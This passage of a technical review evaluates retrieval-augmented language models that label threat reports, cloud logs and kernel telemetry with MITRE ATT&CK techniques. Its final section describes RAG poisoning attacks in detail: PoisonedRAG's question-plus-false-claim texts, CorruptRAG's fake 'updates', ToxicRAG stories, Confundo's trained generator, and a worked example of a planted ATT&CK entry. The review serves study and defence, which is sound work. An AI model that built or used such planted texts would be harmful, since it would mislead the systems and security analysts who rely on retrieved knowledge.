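The last term is the technique's share of past labels under that tactic. Under Initial Access, for example, Phishing starts with a higher score than Hardware Additions, which is much rarer. At most 3 × 15 = 45 of about 200 candidates remain, so the first choice removes at least about 1 − 45/200 = 77.5% of them. A small neural network reorders the remaining candidates, and Llama 3 8B receives their definitions grouped by tactic. The reference text shrinks from about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4,500.

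H-TechniqueRAG scored 72.1 and 69.8 on two datasets, compared with 68.3 and 66.0 for TechniqueRAG. It also cut the time per text from 2,180 to 820 milliseconds and the number of model calls from five to two.

These gains are measured against an unusual version of TechniqueRAG. Morbiato and colleagues describe it as searching all 200 techniques and passing on 200 candidates, whereas the original searched labelled examples and passed on three. A second problem is that their own system without the tactic step has exactly the same F1 score, ranking score and running time as TechniqueRAG, although it should still have had the other improvements. The two rows of results may come from a single run, in which case the 3.8-point gain belongs to the whole package and it is unknown how much comes from choosing the tactic first.

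H-TechniqueRAG's performance also drops more on unfamiliar data than the paper's comparison suggests. On TRAM, a dataset not used in training, it scored 66.3 and TechniqueRAG scored 61.2. The paper reports these as drops of 4.9% and 10.4%, but it uses a different starting dataset for each. Measured from the same dataset, the drops are 8.0% and 10.4%.

### When the first choice is wrong

The 45 techniques can't include the right one unless the right tactic is among the three. Morbiato and colleagues say the top three include the right tactic more than 95% of the time, but they still trace 35% of the system's errors to a wrong tactic. The system searches all techniques again when its highest confidence is below 0.3, so a wrong tactic that it is confident about won't trigger the second search. According to the paper, this fallback mitigates 60% of the errors caused by wrong tactics, although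 removing it lowers F1 by only 0.6 points.

The design also assumes that each technique belongs to exactly one tactic, but ATT&CK techniques can belong to several. The DLL hijacking in the GPT-3.5 test, for example, belonged to three. If the system files such a technique only under Persistence, a sentence about avoiding detection may lead it to search under another tactic. Persistence and Defense Evasion were among the harder tactics for it to identify, which Morbiato and colleagues attribute to their overlapping techniques.

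### Seven open models on incident reports

Single-label tests leave out much of what makes threat reports hard to classify. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,076 sentences in 83 accounts of real intrusions. Their annotators found no technique in 795 sentences and at least two in 515. The most common technique appears 229 times, while 27 techniques appear only once.

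The team ran seven open models with between 8 billion and 236 billion parameters. Each prompt listed all 211 techniques in that version of ATT&CK, so the models didn't have to recall the codes. The team also varied three settings: the number of worked examples (zero or three), the type of response (a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning), and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output (0 or 0.5). Of the 56 combinations (7 × 2 × 2 × 2), 53 produced results.

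DeepSeek-V2.5, the largest model, achieved the highest pooled F1 score, 22 out of 100, with three examples, reasoning and a temperature of 0. Changing the temperature moved scores by less than a point. Reasoning added 2 to 5 points for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B but made little difference for the other models. Larger models generally scored higher, but the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS averaged 2, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 9.

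Many errors came from matching a single word to a technique's name. One report said that attackers had "staged" a ransomware program on each machine, which is Ingress Tool Transfer. Gemma 3 27B chose Data Staged, a technique for collecting stolen files before sending them out. Llama 3.1 70B labelled a remark about evading detection of "command line execution" as Hijack Execution Flow, although the sentence described no technique.

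In the retrieval condition, Llama 3.1 70B was given three examples and also the five closest technique definitions, and it ran without reasoning. It scored 32, with a recall of 41 and a precision of 27, so nearly three-quarters of its labels were wrong. Ryan and colleagues give no score for the same settings without retrieval. The closest comparison is a run of the same model with reasoning, which scored 21. Reasoning had helped this model in other runs, so the missing baseline was probably no higher than 21, and retrieval probably added at least 11 points.

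### Definitions that overlap

Retrieving the right definition is of limited use if two definitions fit. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity*, give the example "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert could assume the credentials came from memory and choose OS Credential Dumping, while another could assume they were stored in a badly protected file and choose Unsecured Credentials. MITRE's definitions describe each technique but often don't explain how to distinguish it from similar ones.

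The SAMF system adds missing comparisons between attack techniques to the knowledge base. A language model reads groups of similar labelled sentences together with the official definitions. For each group, it describes the shared situation, such as "Adversary uses tools to gather credentials", and how each candidate technique differs in that situation. The resulting 7,794 entries average 56 words, compared with 177 for an official definition. To label a sentence, SAMF retrieves the entries with similar situations, picks a technique, then checks that choice against the distinguishing details. This takes three model calls instead of one.

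Meng and colleagues merged sub-techniques into their parent techniques and averaged F1 over techniques, so these scores aren't comparable with TechniqueRAG's on the same two datasets.

| System | Procedures | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompting alone | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, retrieved definitions | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, retrieved examples | 53.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, SAMF | 64.1 | 39.1 |
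| GPT-5.2, prompting alone | 59.2 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting alone | 63.8 | 33.9 |
| TTPXHunter, trained on Procedures | 88.3 | 31.3 |

Retrieval greatly helps Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without retrieval outperformed Qwen with retrieved definitions. Ordinary definitions may add much less to models that strong. The team didn't test this, but running GPT-5.2's answers through SAMF's checking step raised its score by 8 points on Procedures and 6 on Expert. Written comparisons can therefore still help a model that already knows the catalogue well.

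TechniqueRAG tries to resolve ambiguity by retrieving examples, but in Meng and colleagues' test, examples did hardly better than definitions. H-TechniqueRAG can separate techniques that sound alike if they serve different tactics, but this doesn't help with the two readings of the server sentence, since both techniques belong to Credential Access. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a third of misclassifications confused techniques within one tactic.

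SAMF's weakness is that its comparisons come from labelled examples, so they reflect how past annotators distinguished between techniques, which may differ from how MITRE would. An error in a comparison effectively becomes ground truth for every sentence that retrieves that comparison.

### Experts who disagree

Those annotators often disagree. Meng and colleagues cite a dataset on which two annotators' labels, compared with each other, had an F1 score of only 54. They also cite a study of three security vendors whose products had detected the same malicious items. The vendors' technique labels had nothing in common for 51% of the items.

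GPT-4o scores much lower on Expert (51.30) than on Procedures (91.09), but its Expert score may not be far below what a second expert would get. This is only a rough guide because the datasets are different. Procedures avoids the problem of experts disagreeing because its labels all come from MITRE.

Some answers scored as errors are reasonable. Lekssays and colleagues describe a sentence in which attackers used the remote-control program UltraVNC to connect to an unusual port. The official label was Non-Standard Port alone. TechniqueRAG returned the sub-technique for VNC remote access, which also fits but was scored as wrong. Schuurman found that some labels in the TRAM data were attached to fragments of one to four words that described no action.

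Ryan and colleagues dealt with disagreement most directly. They relabelled 981 sentences with low agreement and settled the remaining disputes in a meeting. Their final agreement was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 49 of the 114 techniques stayed below their target of 0.7.

### Trained classifiers as rivals

A small classifier can beat retrieval when it has good labels to learn from. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) trained RoBERTa, a compact language model from 2019, on 1,086 vulnerability records labelled by MITRE's analysts. For 121 other records, its top five suggestions included 68.6% of the right techniques, while ranking technique definitions by embedding similarity found 32.2%. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy later noticed that they had inflated the classifier's score by using the test records to pick its best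 version. The corrected figure was 67.3%.

The losing method was only the retrieval step, with no language model to read the results, so the study doesn't show that a classifier beats full RAG. Schuurman came closer to testing that. His best RAG system had a pooled F1 score of 21.70, against 51.80 for MITRE's fine-tuned TRAM classifier. When the scores were averaged over techniques, the gap narrowed to 23.93 against 25.10, because RAG found many more of the rare techniques. TRAM had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

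That advantage can disappear on new text. TTPXHunter, a classifier trained on Procedures, scored 88.3 on Procedures but 31.3 on Expert, below every retrieval method that Meng and colleagues tried. SAMF's checking step then raised its Expert score by 7 points but lowered its Procedures score by 4.

Classifiers are also slow to add new techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's covers only 57, because they excluded any with fewer than five training examples. They had a language model label up to 984 more records, but its labels agreed with the experts' at a rate of only about 0.39 and brought no reliable gain. H-TechniqueRAG can search for a new technique as soon as someone adds its definition. TechniqueRAG is in between, since its store contains only labelled examples and a search can't find a technique that has none. Classifiers do have practical advantages, though. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's runs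 on an ordinary processor, so a team can keep unpublished vulnerability reports in-house.

Their study also shows how an official source can fill a store with bad labels. MITRE's catalogues link each type of weakness to attack patterns and those patterns to ATT&CK techniques, so a program can label vulnerabilities by following the links. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined the output of one such program for 39,156 vulnerabilities. It gave the typical labelled vulnerability eight techniques and attached one obscure technique, which involves the Windows PATH setting, to 53% of them. A team that loaded these labels into its knowledge base would mislead the model about roughly half of all vulnerabilities, even without an attacker.

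## Classifying cloud logs and kernel telemetry

Whoever writes a threat report has already worked out what the attacker did. Defenders in the middle of an incident usually have only the records their machines write automatically. These records are harder to match to ATT&CK's definitions because they lack the cues of natural language, scatter one action over many entries, and don't mark where the next action begins (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025, *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*).

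### Turning a record into a query

Embedding models learn mostly from ordinary text, so they represent a log code such as E23 poorly. In *NLLog*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) replaced each code in a supercomputer's logs with a sentence about which component did what and how serious it was. The F1 score for spotting abnormal sessions rose from 88.53% to 97.00%. On logs from a file-storage system, where codes already scored 99.76%, sentences added almost nothing. The task did not involve naming techniques, so this is only indirect evidence that rewording a record would help a search through ATT&CK.

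Rewording an alert can't add information that the sensor didn't record. Hans and colleagues ran their system on network alerts from an exercise in which professional hackers attacked a simulated company, and compared its labels with labels drawn from the hackers' own notes. The tactics the system named usually matched those from the notes, but it missed many tactics that play out inside a machine. Encryption also limited what the network sensors could record. Both sets of labels came from language models, so the comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy.

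The systems differ in what they send to the retriever. Hans and colleagues had a model group related alerts into short summaries of actions and then looked up each action in ATT&CK. In the CloudTrail study below, a model writes a search query in plain English for each event. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) describes a detector that uses no ATT&CK labels and turns each process record into a sentence before embedding it. The kernel-telemetry study skips this step and embeds the text of a graph.

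### CloudTrail with and without retrieval

CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), records who called which function, on what resource and when. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for AWS Cloud Threat Detection and Modelling*, Adediran, Awuson-David and Ahmed (2026) ran 20 attacks in a test account using Stratus Red Team, a tool that imitates known attacks. They sampled 200 of the resulting 1,724 events and describe the sample as 122 malicious and 78 benign.

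Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the events twice, once by prompting alone and once with retrieval, for which it also wrote the search queries. Retrieval raised accuracy from 46% to 78%, precision from 69% to 85%, and F1 from 45% to 80% (79% in the paper's table of results). It also raised the cost per event from $0.00163 to $0.00376 and the time per event from 1.5 to 4.1 seconds.

The store held ATT&CK's cloud pages, the AWS Threat Technique Catalogue (Amazon's own list of attacks on its services), threat reports and security blogs. The annotator used the same ATT&CK pages and AWS catalogue to label the events. A real security team would also give Gemini these references, but part of the gain from retrieval may come from learning the annotator's conventions rather than from understanding the attacks better.

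The accuracy gain is 156 − 92 = 64 events, and 63 events in the paper's breakdown carry the label Credentials In Files. The system with retrieval got all 63 right. Adediran and colleagues say the baseline failed on this technique but don't give a count. If it missed all 63, they account for nearly the whole gain. Their example of the technique is a GetParameter request for AWS to decrypt a stored value. That doesn't obviously involve a file, so a model could recognise credential theft and still choose a different credential technique.

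Stratus Red Team also writes its own name into the event field that identifies the calling software, and the annotator used that name to tell malicious events from benign ones. The paper doesn't mention hiding the name from Gemini. Both versions presumably received it, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. But it may have made malicious events easier to recognise than they would be in a real intrusion.

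### What a sample of 200 can support

If the 200 events were independent, the margin of error on an accuracy p would be about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

This gives 78% ± 6 points with retrieval and 46% ± 7 points without, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. But the malicious events came from 20 scripted attacks in one account, and many were probably near-copies of each other. The sample is evidence that retrieval helped Gemini on these attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would help as much elsewhere.

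The results for individual tactics are even less conclusive. The 100% for Initial Access comes from a single event. Exfiltration scored 57% (4 of 7), which is consistent with a true rate between about 25% and 84%.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its breakdowns by technique and by tactic each cover 167 malicious events instead of 122, and its severity breakdown, which includes benign events, totals 245. The abstract reports 90% agreement between annotators, but the methods section describes only one annotator. These discrepancies make it impossible to reconstruct the headline scores from the published figures, though they don't show that the gain is false.

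The account of the errors is also confused. Adediran and colleagues attribute 60% of them (26% elsewhere in the paper) to a "retrieval-generation gap" and conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But they define this gap as cases where the search found the right text and Gemini failed to use it. In their example, somebody changed a storage bucket's access policy to let in an outside account. The search returned the right technique, Transfer Data to Cloud Account, along with Disable Cloud Logs, and Gemini chose the second. Gemini made the mistake here, though a better retriever might help by leaving out the distracting page.

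The system wrongly flagged 12.8% of benign events in the sample, a rate the paper calls manageable. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, since 100,000 benign events would produce 12,800 of them at that rate.

### Kernel telemetry and three prompts

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open a file or start another program. Intruders therefore can't easily avoid leaving traces in its records, but the records are very long. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) ran 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack scripts sorted by technique. Each test produced more than 62,000 lines of records on average.

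The Trace2ATT&CK system first builds a provenance graph, a diagram of causes and effects on the machine. Its nodes are processes, commands, files and network addresses, and its links record events such as one process starting another or deleting a file. The system then keeps only the processes and commands, merges repeats, and notes how often each command ran. It gives the language model this smaller execution graph as text. The team masked the technique codes that the test scripts had left in the commands, because the model could otherwise have copied the answer.

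With raw records, the best local model, gpt-oss-120b, found the right technique in only 16.4% of all tests, mostly because more than half of the inputs exceeded its 32,000-token limit. With the smaller execution graph, no input exceeded the limit and the figure rose to 66.57%. Both runs used retrieval, so the way the team presented the records mattered far more here than any retrieved text.

Lupinacci and colleagues ran seven models on their own hardware, because command lines can contain passwords that a company wouldn't want to send to an outside provider. They compared three prompts:

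- The base prompt contained the graph and instructions.
- The taxonomy prompt added the code and name of every ATT&CK technique, but no definitions.
- The retrieval prompt added five chunks of technique descriptions to the base prompt. The system found these by embedding the graph and searching a local copy of ATT&CK.

The search favours chunks that differ from those it has already picked. This makes the results more varied, but the search may skip a close sibling of the first result, which may be the right answer at sub-technique level.

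Each model gave five ranked guesses. HR@5 (hit rate at five) is the share of cases with the right label among them:

HR@5 = 100 × (cases with the right label among the five guesses) / (all scored cases)

HR@5 is more lenient than F1, because it doesn't penalize four wrong guesses if the fifth is right. When the right label was among the five guesses, it was usually first or second. The table gives each model's HR@5 with the base prompt and the points gained from each addition. Sub-technique scores cover the 214 tests with a sub-technique label, which the guess had to match exactly.

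| Model | Technique, base | Taxonomy | Retrieval | Sub-technique, base | Taxonomy | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| foundation-sec-8b | 49.20 | +7.07 | +1.78 | 27.78 | +6.56 | +6.94 |
| qwen3.5-9b | 43.01 | +8.39 | +6.99 | 13.97 | +8.94 | +8.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.79 | +2.96 | +2.82 | 16.11 | +9.48 | +15.44 |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 54.76 | +8.93 | +10.66 | 31.31 | +5.14 | +0.93 |
| deepseek-r1-32b | 29.97 | +8.07 | +7.21 | 4.21 | +5.14 | +7.94 |
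| llama-3.3-70b | 35.26 | +5.20 | +3.18 | 13.55 | +8.41 | +3.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.58 | +4.06 | +5.99 | 33.33 | +10.33 | +12.93 |
| Average gain | | +6.38 | +5.52 | | +7.71 | +8.03 |

### Searching for definitions or listing the names

On average, a fixed list of names helped about as much as a search for definitions. The two results are closer than the table suggests, because the percentages leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't read. For qwen3.5-9b, the published figures imply 286 scored cases with the base prompt and 314 with retrieval, although the paper reports almost no unreadable answers for that model. Converting the percentages to counts, and treating every missing answer as wrong, gives the seven models a combined 1,049 correct techniques out of 2,429 with the base prompt, 1,196 with the taxonomy and 1,191 with retrieval. For sub-techniques, the counts are 290,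 401 and 406 out of 1,498.

The list helps because the models often recognised a technique but gave it the wrong code, a weakness Schuurman also found in threat reports. Retrieved text can also correct codes, but only for techniques that the search finds. Some of the gain from retrieval may therefore come from names and codes, with the definitions adding little.

Search can still be useful. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the list and retrieval as complementary, and for gpt-oss-20b, retrieval beat the list by about 6 points on sub-techniques. But the list beat retrieval by about 5 points for llama-3.3-70b, and the team never put both in one prompt. The closest evidence on combining them is a test by Ryan and colleagues, in which retrieval probably helped even though the prompts already listed every technique. Their queries were English sentences, though, which resemble ATT&CK's definitions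 much more than a graph does.

To isolate the effect of the search, one would have to compare giving the model the retrieved definitions with giving it all the definitions at once. At Meng and colleagues' average of 177 words per definition, the 700 or so for company networks would total about 124,000 words. That is too long for the local models, which are limited to 32,000 tokens, but could fit in a model with a longer context. A control with five randomly chosen definitions would take less compute and show whether the choice of text matters at all. The paper also doesn't report how often the right definition was among the five chunks. In the GPT-3.5 test, that rate accounted for most of the difference between good and bad results.

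The CloudTrail study can't settle the matter either, because it had no version with a fixed list. Its events covered only nine techniques, so all nine definitions would have fitted easily into Gemini's prompt without a search.

### Whether knowledgeable models gain less

Retrieval improved gemma-4-31b-it's score on sub-techniques by only 0.93 points, from 67 right answers to 69. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that retrieval added little because the model had already memorised the catalogue.

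The rest of the table doesn't fit the explanation well. The same model had the largest retrieval gain on techniques, 10.66 points, and gpt-oss-120b, which started slightly higher on sub-techniques, gained 12.93 points there. Across the seven models, the correlation between base score and retrieval gain is about 0.20 for techniques and −0.08 for sub-techniques. A correlation of −1 would mean that gains shrank in strict proportion as base scores rose. The results don't show even a moderate trend, but seven models are too few to rule one out.

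Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger cloud model that the team ran for comparison, provides better support. It scored 90.91% on techniques and 74.76% on sub-techniques, and retrieval brought no measurable gain. The technique score left little room for improvement, but about a quarter of the sub-technique cases were still wrong, so retrieval had room to help there. The team suggests that Claude may already have learned the definitions in training. The search may also have failed to find the right definitions for the hard cases, but nobody can tell without a hit rate.

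Claude may also have seen the tests in training, since Atomic Red Team is public, and a model may still recognise a familiar script when the codes are masked. The team used ATT&CK labels from April 2026, after every model's training data ended, but a model could still have memorised the labels that didn't change in that release.

Gemini's large gain on CloudTrail suggests that retrieval can still help strong general models. A model that describes ATT&CK accurately may still fail to predict which of its labels a particular annotator attaches to a GetParameter call.

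Base scores are also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of the catalogue, because they depend just as much on how well it can interpret a graph. A fairer test would first have each model define the techniques without retrieval, then compare the retrieval gain on the techniques it defined correctly with the gain on the rest.

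## PoisonedRAG: how a few planted texts decide the answer

The tests so far used stores of genuine, though sometimes unhelpful, text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested a store that an attacker can add to. They planted five short false texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. The attack works because an ordinary RAG system doesn't check whether a retrieved text is true.

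### How stored text becomes ground truth

Texts are ranked by their similarity to the question, so a text can rank high without being true or informative. When Zou and colleagues planted five copies of the question alone, the copies filled the top 5.

The prompt usually leaves out where each retrieved text came from. PoisonedRAG's prompt puts all the texts under the word "Contexts", with no field for an author, date or website. Adding source names helps only if the attacker can't write them too, and a text that cites an official body doesn't necessarily come from it.

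Models often follow the supplied text even when it contradicts what they learned in training. The prompt in PoisonedRAG encourages this by telling the model to answer from the retrieved texts and to reply that it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer, so a model that repeats a planted claim is following its instructions.

### When the text contradicts what the model knows

Without the attack, the system in PoisonedRAG answered 70 of the 100 targeted questions correctly. Under attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 97, so at least 67 answers changed from the right one to the attacker's. The model didn't necessarily override its own knowledge in these cases, because the right answers may have come from genuine texts that the planted ones pushed out. A direct test would ask each question without retrieval, then plant false texts only for the questions the model got right. Pandey tested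 small models this way, but with genuine passages, and even those made Qwen2.5-7B get many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without retrieval.

Indirect evidence comes from a larger model, GPT-3.5. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can ask a model the question without any retrieved text and then discard texts that strongly contradict its answer. In one test on GPT-3.5, this check cut the attack success rate from 32% to 15%. Where the check helped, GPT-3.5 had repeated the planted claim when it was in the prompt, even though a model asked without retrieved text could evidently give an answer that conflicted with it.

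Models sometimes give the right answer despite the planted texts. For a chemistry question, the planted text claimed that the acetate ion is now called the "sulfate ion". GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate", although every text it had received was planted. Zou and colleagues note that the planted text had mentioned the right name, which may have helped. In another case, the planted text claimed that someone else wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated that and then named the real composer. The scoring program counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the wrong name, but the human judges counted it as a failure. Human judging lowered the success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 92%, but left the rate against PaLM 2, the Google model behind the headline result, almost unchanged at 98%.

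Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran PoisonedRAG against ten models. Its success rate ranged from 54% of questions against GPT-4o to 76% against Gemini. Claude gave the most right answers under the attack, 38%, but the attack still succeeded 56% of the time, slightly more often than against GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues call Claude markedly more resistant than the other models, but its advantage was much clearer against planted commands, which succeeded 65% of the time against Claude and 83% to 94% against the other nine. A model that has learned to ignore commands in retrieved text may therefore still base its answers on false statements in that text.

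### What a planted text has to do

A planted text works only if the retriever returns it for the target question (the retrieval condition) and the model then gives the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A text that closely copies the question ranks high but may not contain an answer, while a persuasive false claim may rank too low to reach the model.

Zou and colleagues therefore build each text P from two parts:

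P = S + I

GPT-4 writes I, a false claim of about 30 words. The attacker tests it by giving it to a model as the only context, and GPT-4 tries again if the model doesn't produce the wanted answer. This took an average of 1.62 attempts on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with a store drawn from Wikipedia. S is meant to make the text rank high. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the target question as S. One who has the retriever's parameters can adjust S word by word to raise the text's similarity to the question further, but the success rate on Natural Questions was 97% either way.

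The team also planted each part alone. The middle column gives the average share of the five places that the planted texts took.

| Planted text | Share of the top 5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 100% | 3% |
| False claim only (I) | 48% | 69% |
| Both (S + I) | 96% | 97% |

The claim does most of the work, and the question makes sure that the model reads it.

Each of the 100 target questions had one short factual answer, and GPT-4 chose the wrong answer that the attack tried to produce. Short answers made scoring easy, but the test leaves out open-ended questions, where an attacker might want to shift the emphasis of an answer instead of swapping a name. On two other question sets, the attack succeeded 99% of the time for HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 91% for MS-MARCO (web searches). Across eight models, success on Natural Questions ranged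 from 88% to 97%.

In the test closest to security classification, the model had to mark factual claims as supported, refuted or undecidable based on the retrieved texts. Assigning an ATT&CK label is similar because the model also chooses from a fixed list based on reference text. The attack caused the wrong verdict on 97% of the targeted claims.

The planted texts hardly affected anything else. Of 1,000 other questions, only three brought up a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

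### Places in the top-k

The five planted texts for a question made up about 0.0002% of the store but 96% of the text given to the model. The second figure is the one that matters, as the earlier example with three ATT&CK definitions shows. In that example, the query describes intruders who copied credentials out of memory, and k is 2. Suppose an attacker adds an entry that repeats the wording of such queries and falsely lists copying from memory under Credentials from Password Stores (T1555). Because of the shared wording, the entry gets a similarity of 0.86 (an invented figure).

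| Store | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | OS Credential Dumping (0.82) | Credentials from Password Stores (0.71) |
| One planted entry | Planted entry (0.86) | OS Credential Dumping (0.82) |
| Two planted entries | Planted entry (0.86) | Planted entry (0.86) |

One planted entry displaces the second genuine definition, which would have shown what T1555 really covers. The prompt still includes the right answer, but also a text that contradicts it. Two planted entries displace both genuine definitions, so the model can answer correctly only from its own knowledge. Adding a million definitions on unrelated subjects wouldn't change the table, because none of them would reach 0.82.

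Zou and colleagues confirmed this on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts, nearly eight times as large as the first. The attack on the same questions succeeded 95% of the time. They also fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the model received and measured the success rate for each number:

| Planted texts in the top 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
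| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

One planted text among four others was enough to decide about half the answers. In general, if P(m) is the share of questions for which m planted texts reach the top-k, and s(m) is the success rate with m of them, then

attack success rate = P(0)s(0) + P(1)s(1) + … + P(k)s(k)

The size of the store doesn't appear in this formula. On Natural Questions, planted texts took an average of 4.8 of the five places. Interpolating between the last two columns of the table gives a success rate of about 98% for 4.8 texts, close to the measured 97%.

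A larger store does help if the extra texts compete with the planted ones for places in the top 5. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark expanded the Natural Questions store with texts that contain the right answers to the targeted questions. With a medium expansion, the planted texts' share of the top 5 fell from 96% to 48%, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. With a large expansion, the share fell to 19% and the success rate to 3%.

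### From five texts to one

An attacker can't always plant five texts per question, and five similar texts are easier to notice than one. But a single text usually has to compete with genuine ones in the same prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one planted text per question. The text mentions the right answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as current. This makes the genuine texts look outdated too. A second version uses a language model to rewrite the claim as ordinary prose, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions as well.

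With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the two versions succeeded 97% and 95% of the time, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG text. With GPT-4o, the rates were 89% and 85%, compared with 52%. The success rates stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five, so one well-written text could outweigh 29 others. The attacker has to know the right answer, but this is seldom difficult for a factual question.

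*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea but writes the planted text as a short story. The text states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. Across four small models, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. Once a text is in the prompt, its wording seems to matter more than its rank. A planted ToxicRAG text ranked first for only 47% of the Natural Questions queries, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG. But with Llama 3 8B and one planted text per question, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time and PoisonedRAG 32%.

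However, the stores in this test were very small. The Natural Questions store held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so the attacker had written nearly half of it. Planted texts filled 47% of the top 5, about the share that random selection would give, and most of them must have been planted for other questions. The success rate was lowest on MS-MARCO, which had the largest store (9,139 genuine passages). Lu and colleagues also ran each test only once and drew the questions separately for each attack, so small differences between attacks mean little.

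A planted text disguised as an update would be plausible in a security knowledge base, where new entries replace older ones, as when MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic. A model has to accept legitimate updates for retrieval to be useful.

### Split documents and reworded questions

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests have made attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. The planted texts were usually short enough to stay whole during chunking, and the test users asked exactly the question the attacker had predicted. When a program splits a PoisonedRAG text, the false claim may end up in a different chunk from the question that made the text rank high.

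The team tested attacks on a system that cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens and retrieved the top 3, with one planted text per question. On questions about Harry Potter, the best of four earlier attacks, AuthChain, succeeded 54% of the time against Llama 3 8B. When users reworded their questions, the earlier attacks lost a further 40% to 50%.

The Confundo attack reduces these weaknesses by training a small language model to write the planted texts. The model earns a higher reward when its text ranks high, produces the wanted answer, works for several wordings of the question, and still works after a random cut. The texts average 31 words and succeeded 88% of the time, and rewording the questions reduced their success by only 7%. The attacker needed no access to the target system, because success against small stand-in models carried over to larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

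The 2025 benchmark also found a lower success rate for PoisonedRAG. Five planted texts succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, compared with the earlier figure of 97%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the change of model, which was necessary because PaLM 2 is no longer available. The questions and the scoring also affect the results. In the CorruptRAG study, which Zhang also led, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, more often than five did in the benchmark. Success rates from different studies can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the attack.

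In the benchmark, poisoning succeeded less often against chat systems that rewrite each question using the earlier conversation, because the rewritten question matches the planted text less closely. FLARE, which searches only when needed, was also harder to poison.

### Defences that examine the text

Several defences look for signs of poisoning in the retrieved texts or try to limit the influence of any one of them. Each assumes that planted text differs from genuine text in some way. The benchmark compared them on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini:

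| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success (prose version) | Right answers under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 27% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 68% |

#### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing means that a model rewords the question before the search. It is meant to stop planted texts that depend on the question's exact wording, but embeddings are designed to place rewordings close together. In PoisonedRAG's own test, paraphrasing reduced the planted texts' share of the top 5 from 96% to 83%, and the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. In the Confundo test, it weakened the earlier attacks far more than this, probably in part because each had only one planted text. It barely affected Confundo, whose training had included reworded questions.

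#### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after seeing the ones before it. Garbled text gets a high score, so a filter can discard it. One example text from Joint-GCG, an attack that optimises its wording mathematically, scored 94.80, compared with 23.36 for the genuine Harry Potter texts. But a false claim can be as fluent as a true one, and language models write fluently. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts would also discard a large share of the genuine ones.

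Asking a language model to spot malicious texts fails for a similar reason. In Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG study, such a detector caught 95% of the texts that contained commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. A reranker doesn't help much either, because it ranks texts by relevance and planted texts are relevant. The Confundo attack still succeeded 78% of the time after reranking.

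#### Retrieving more texts

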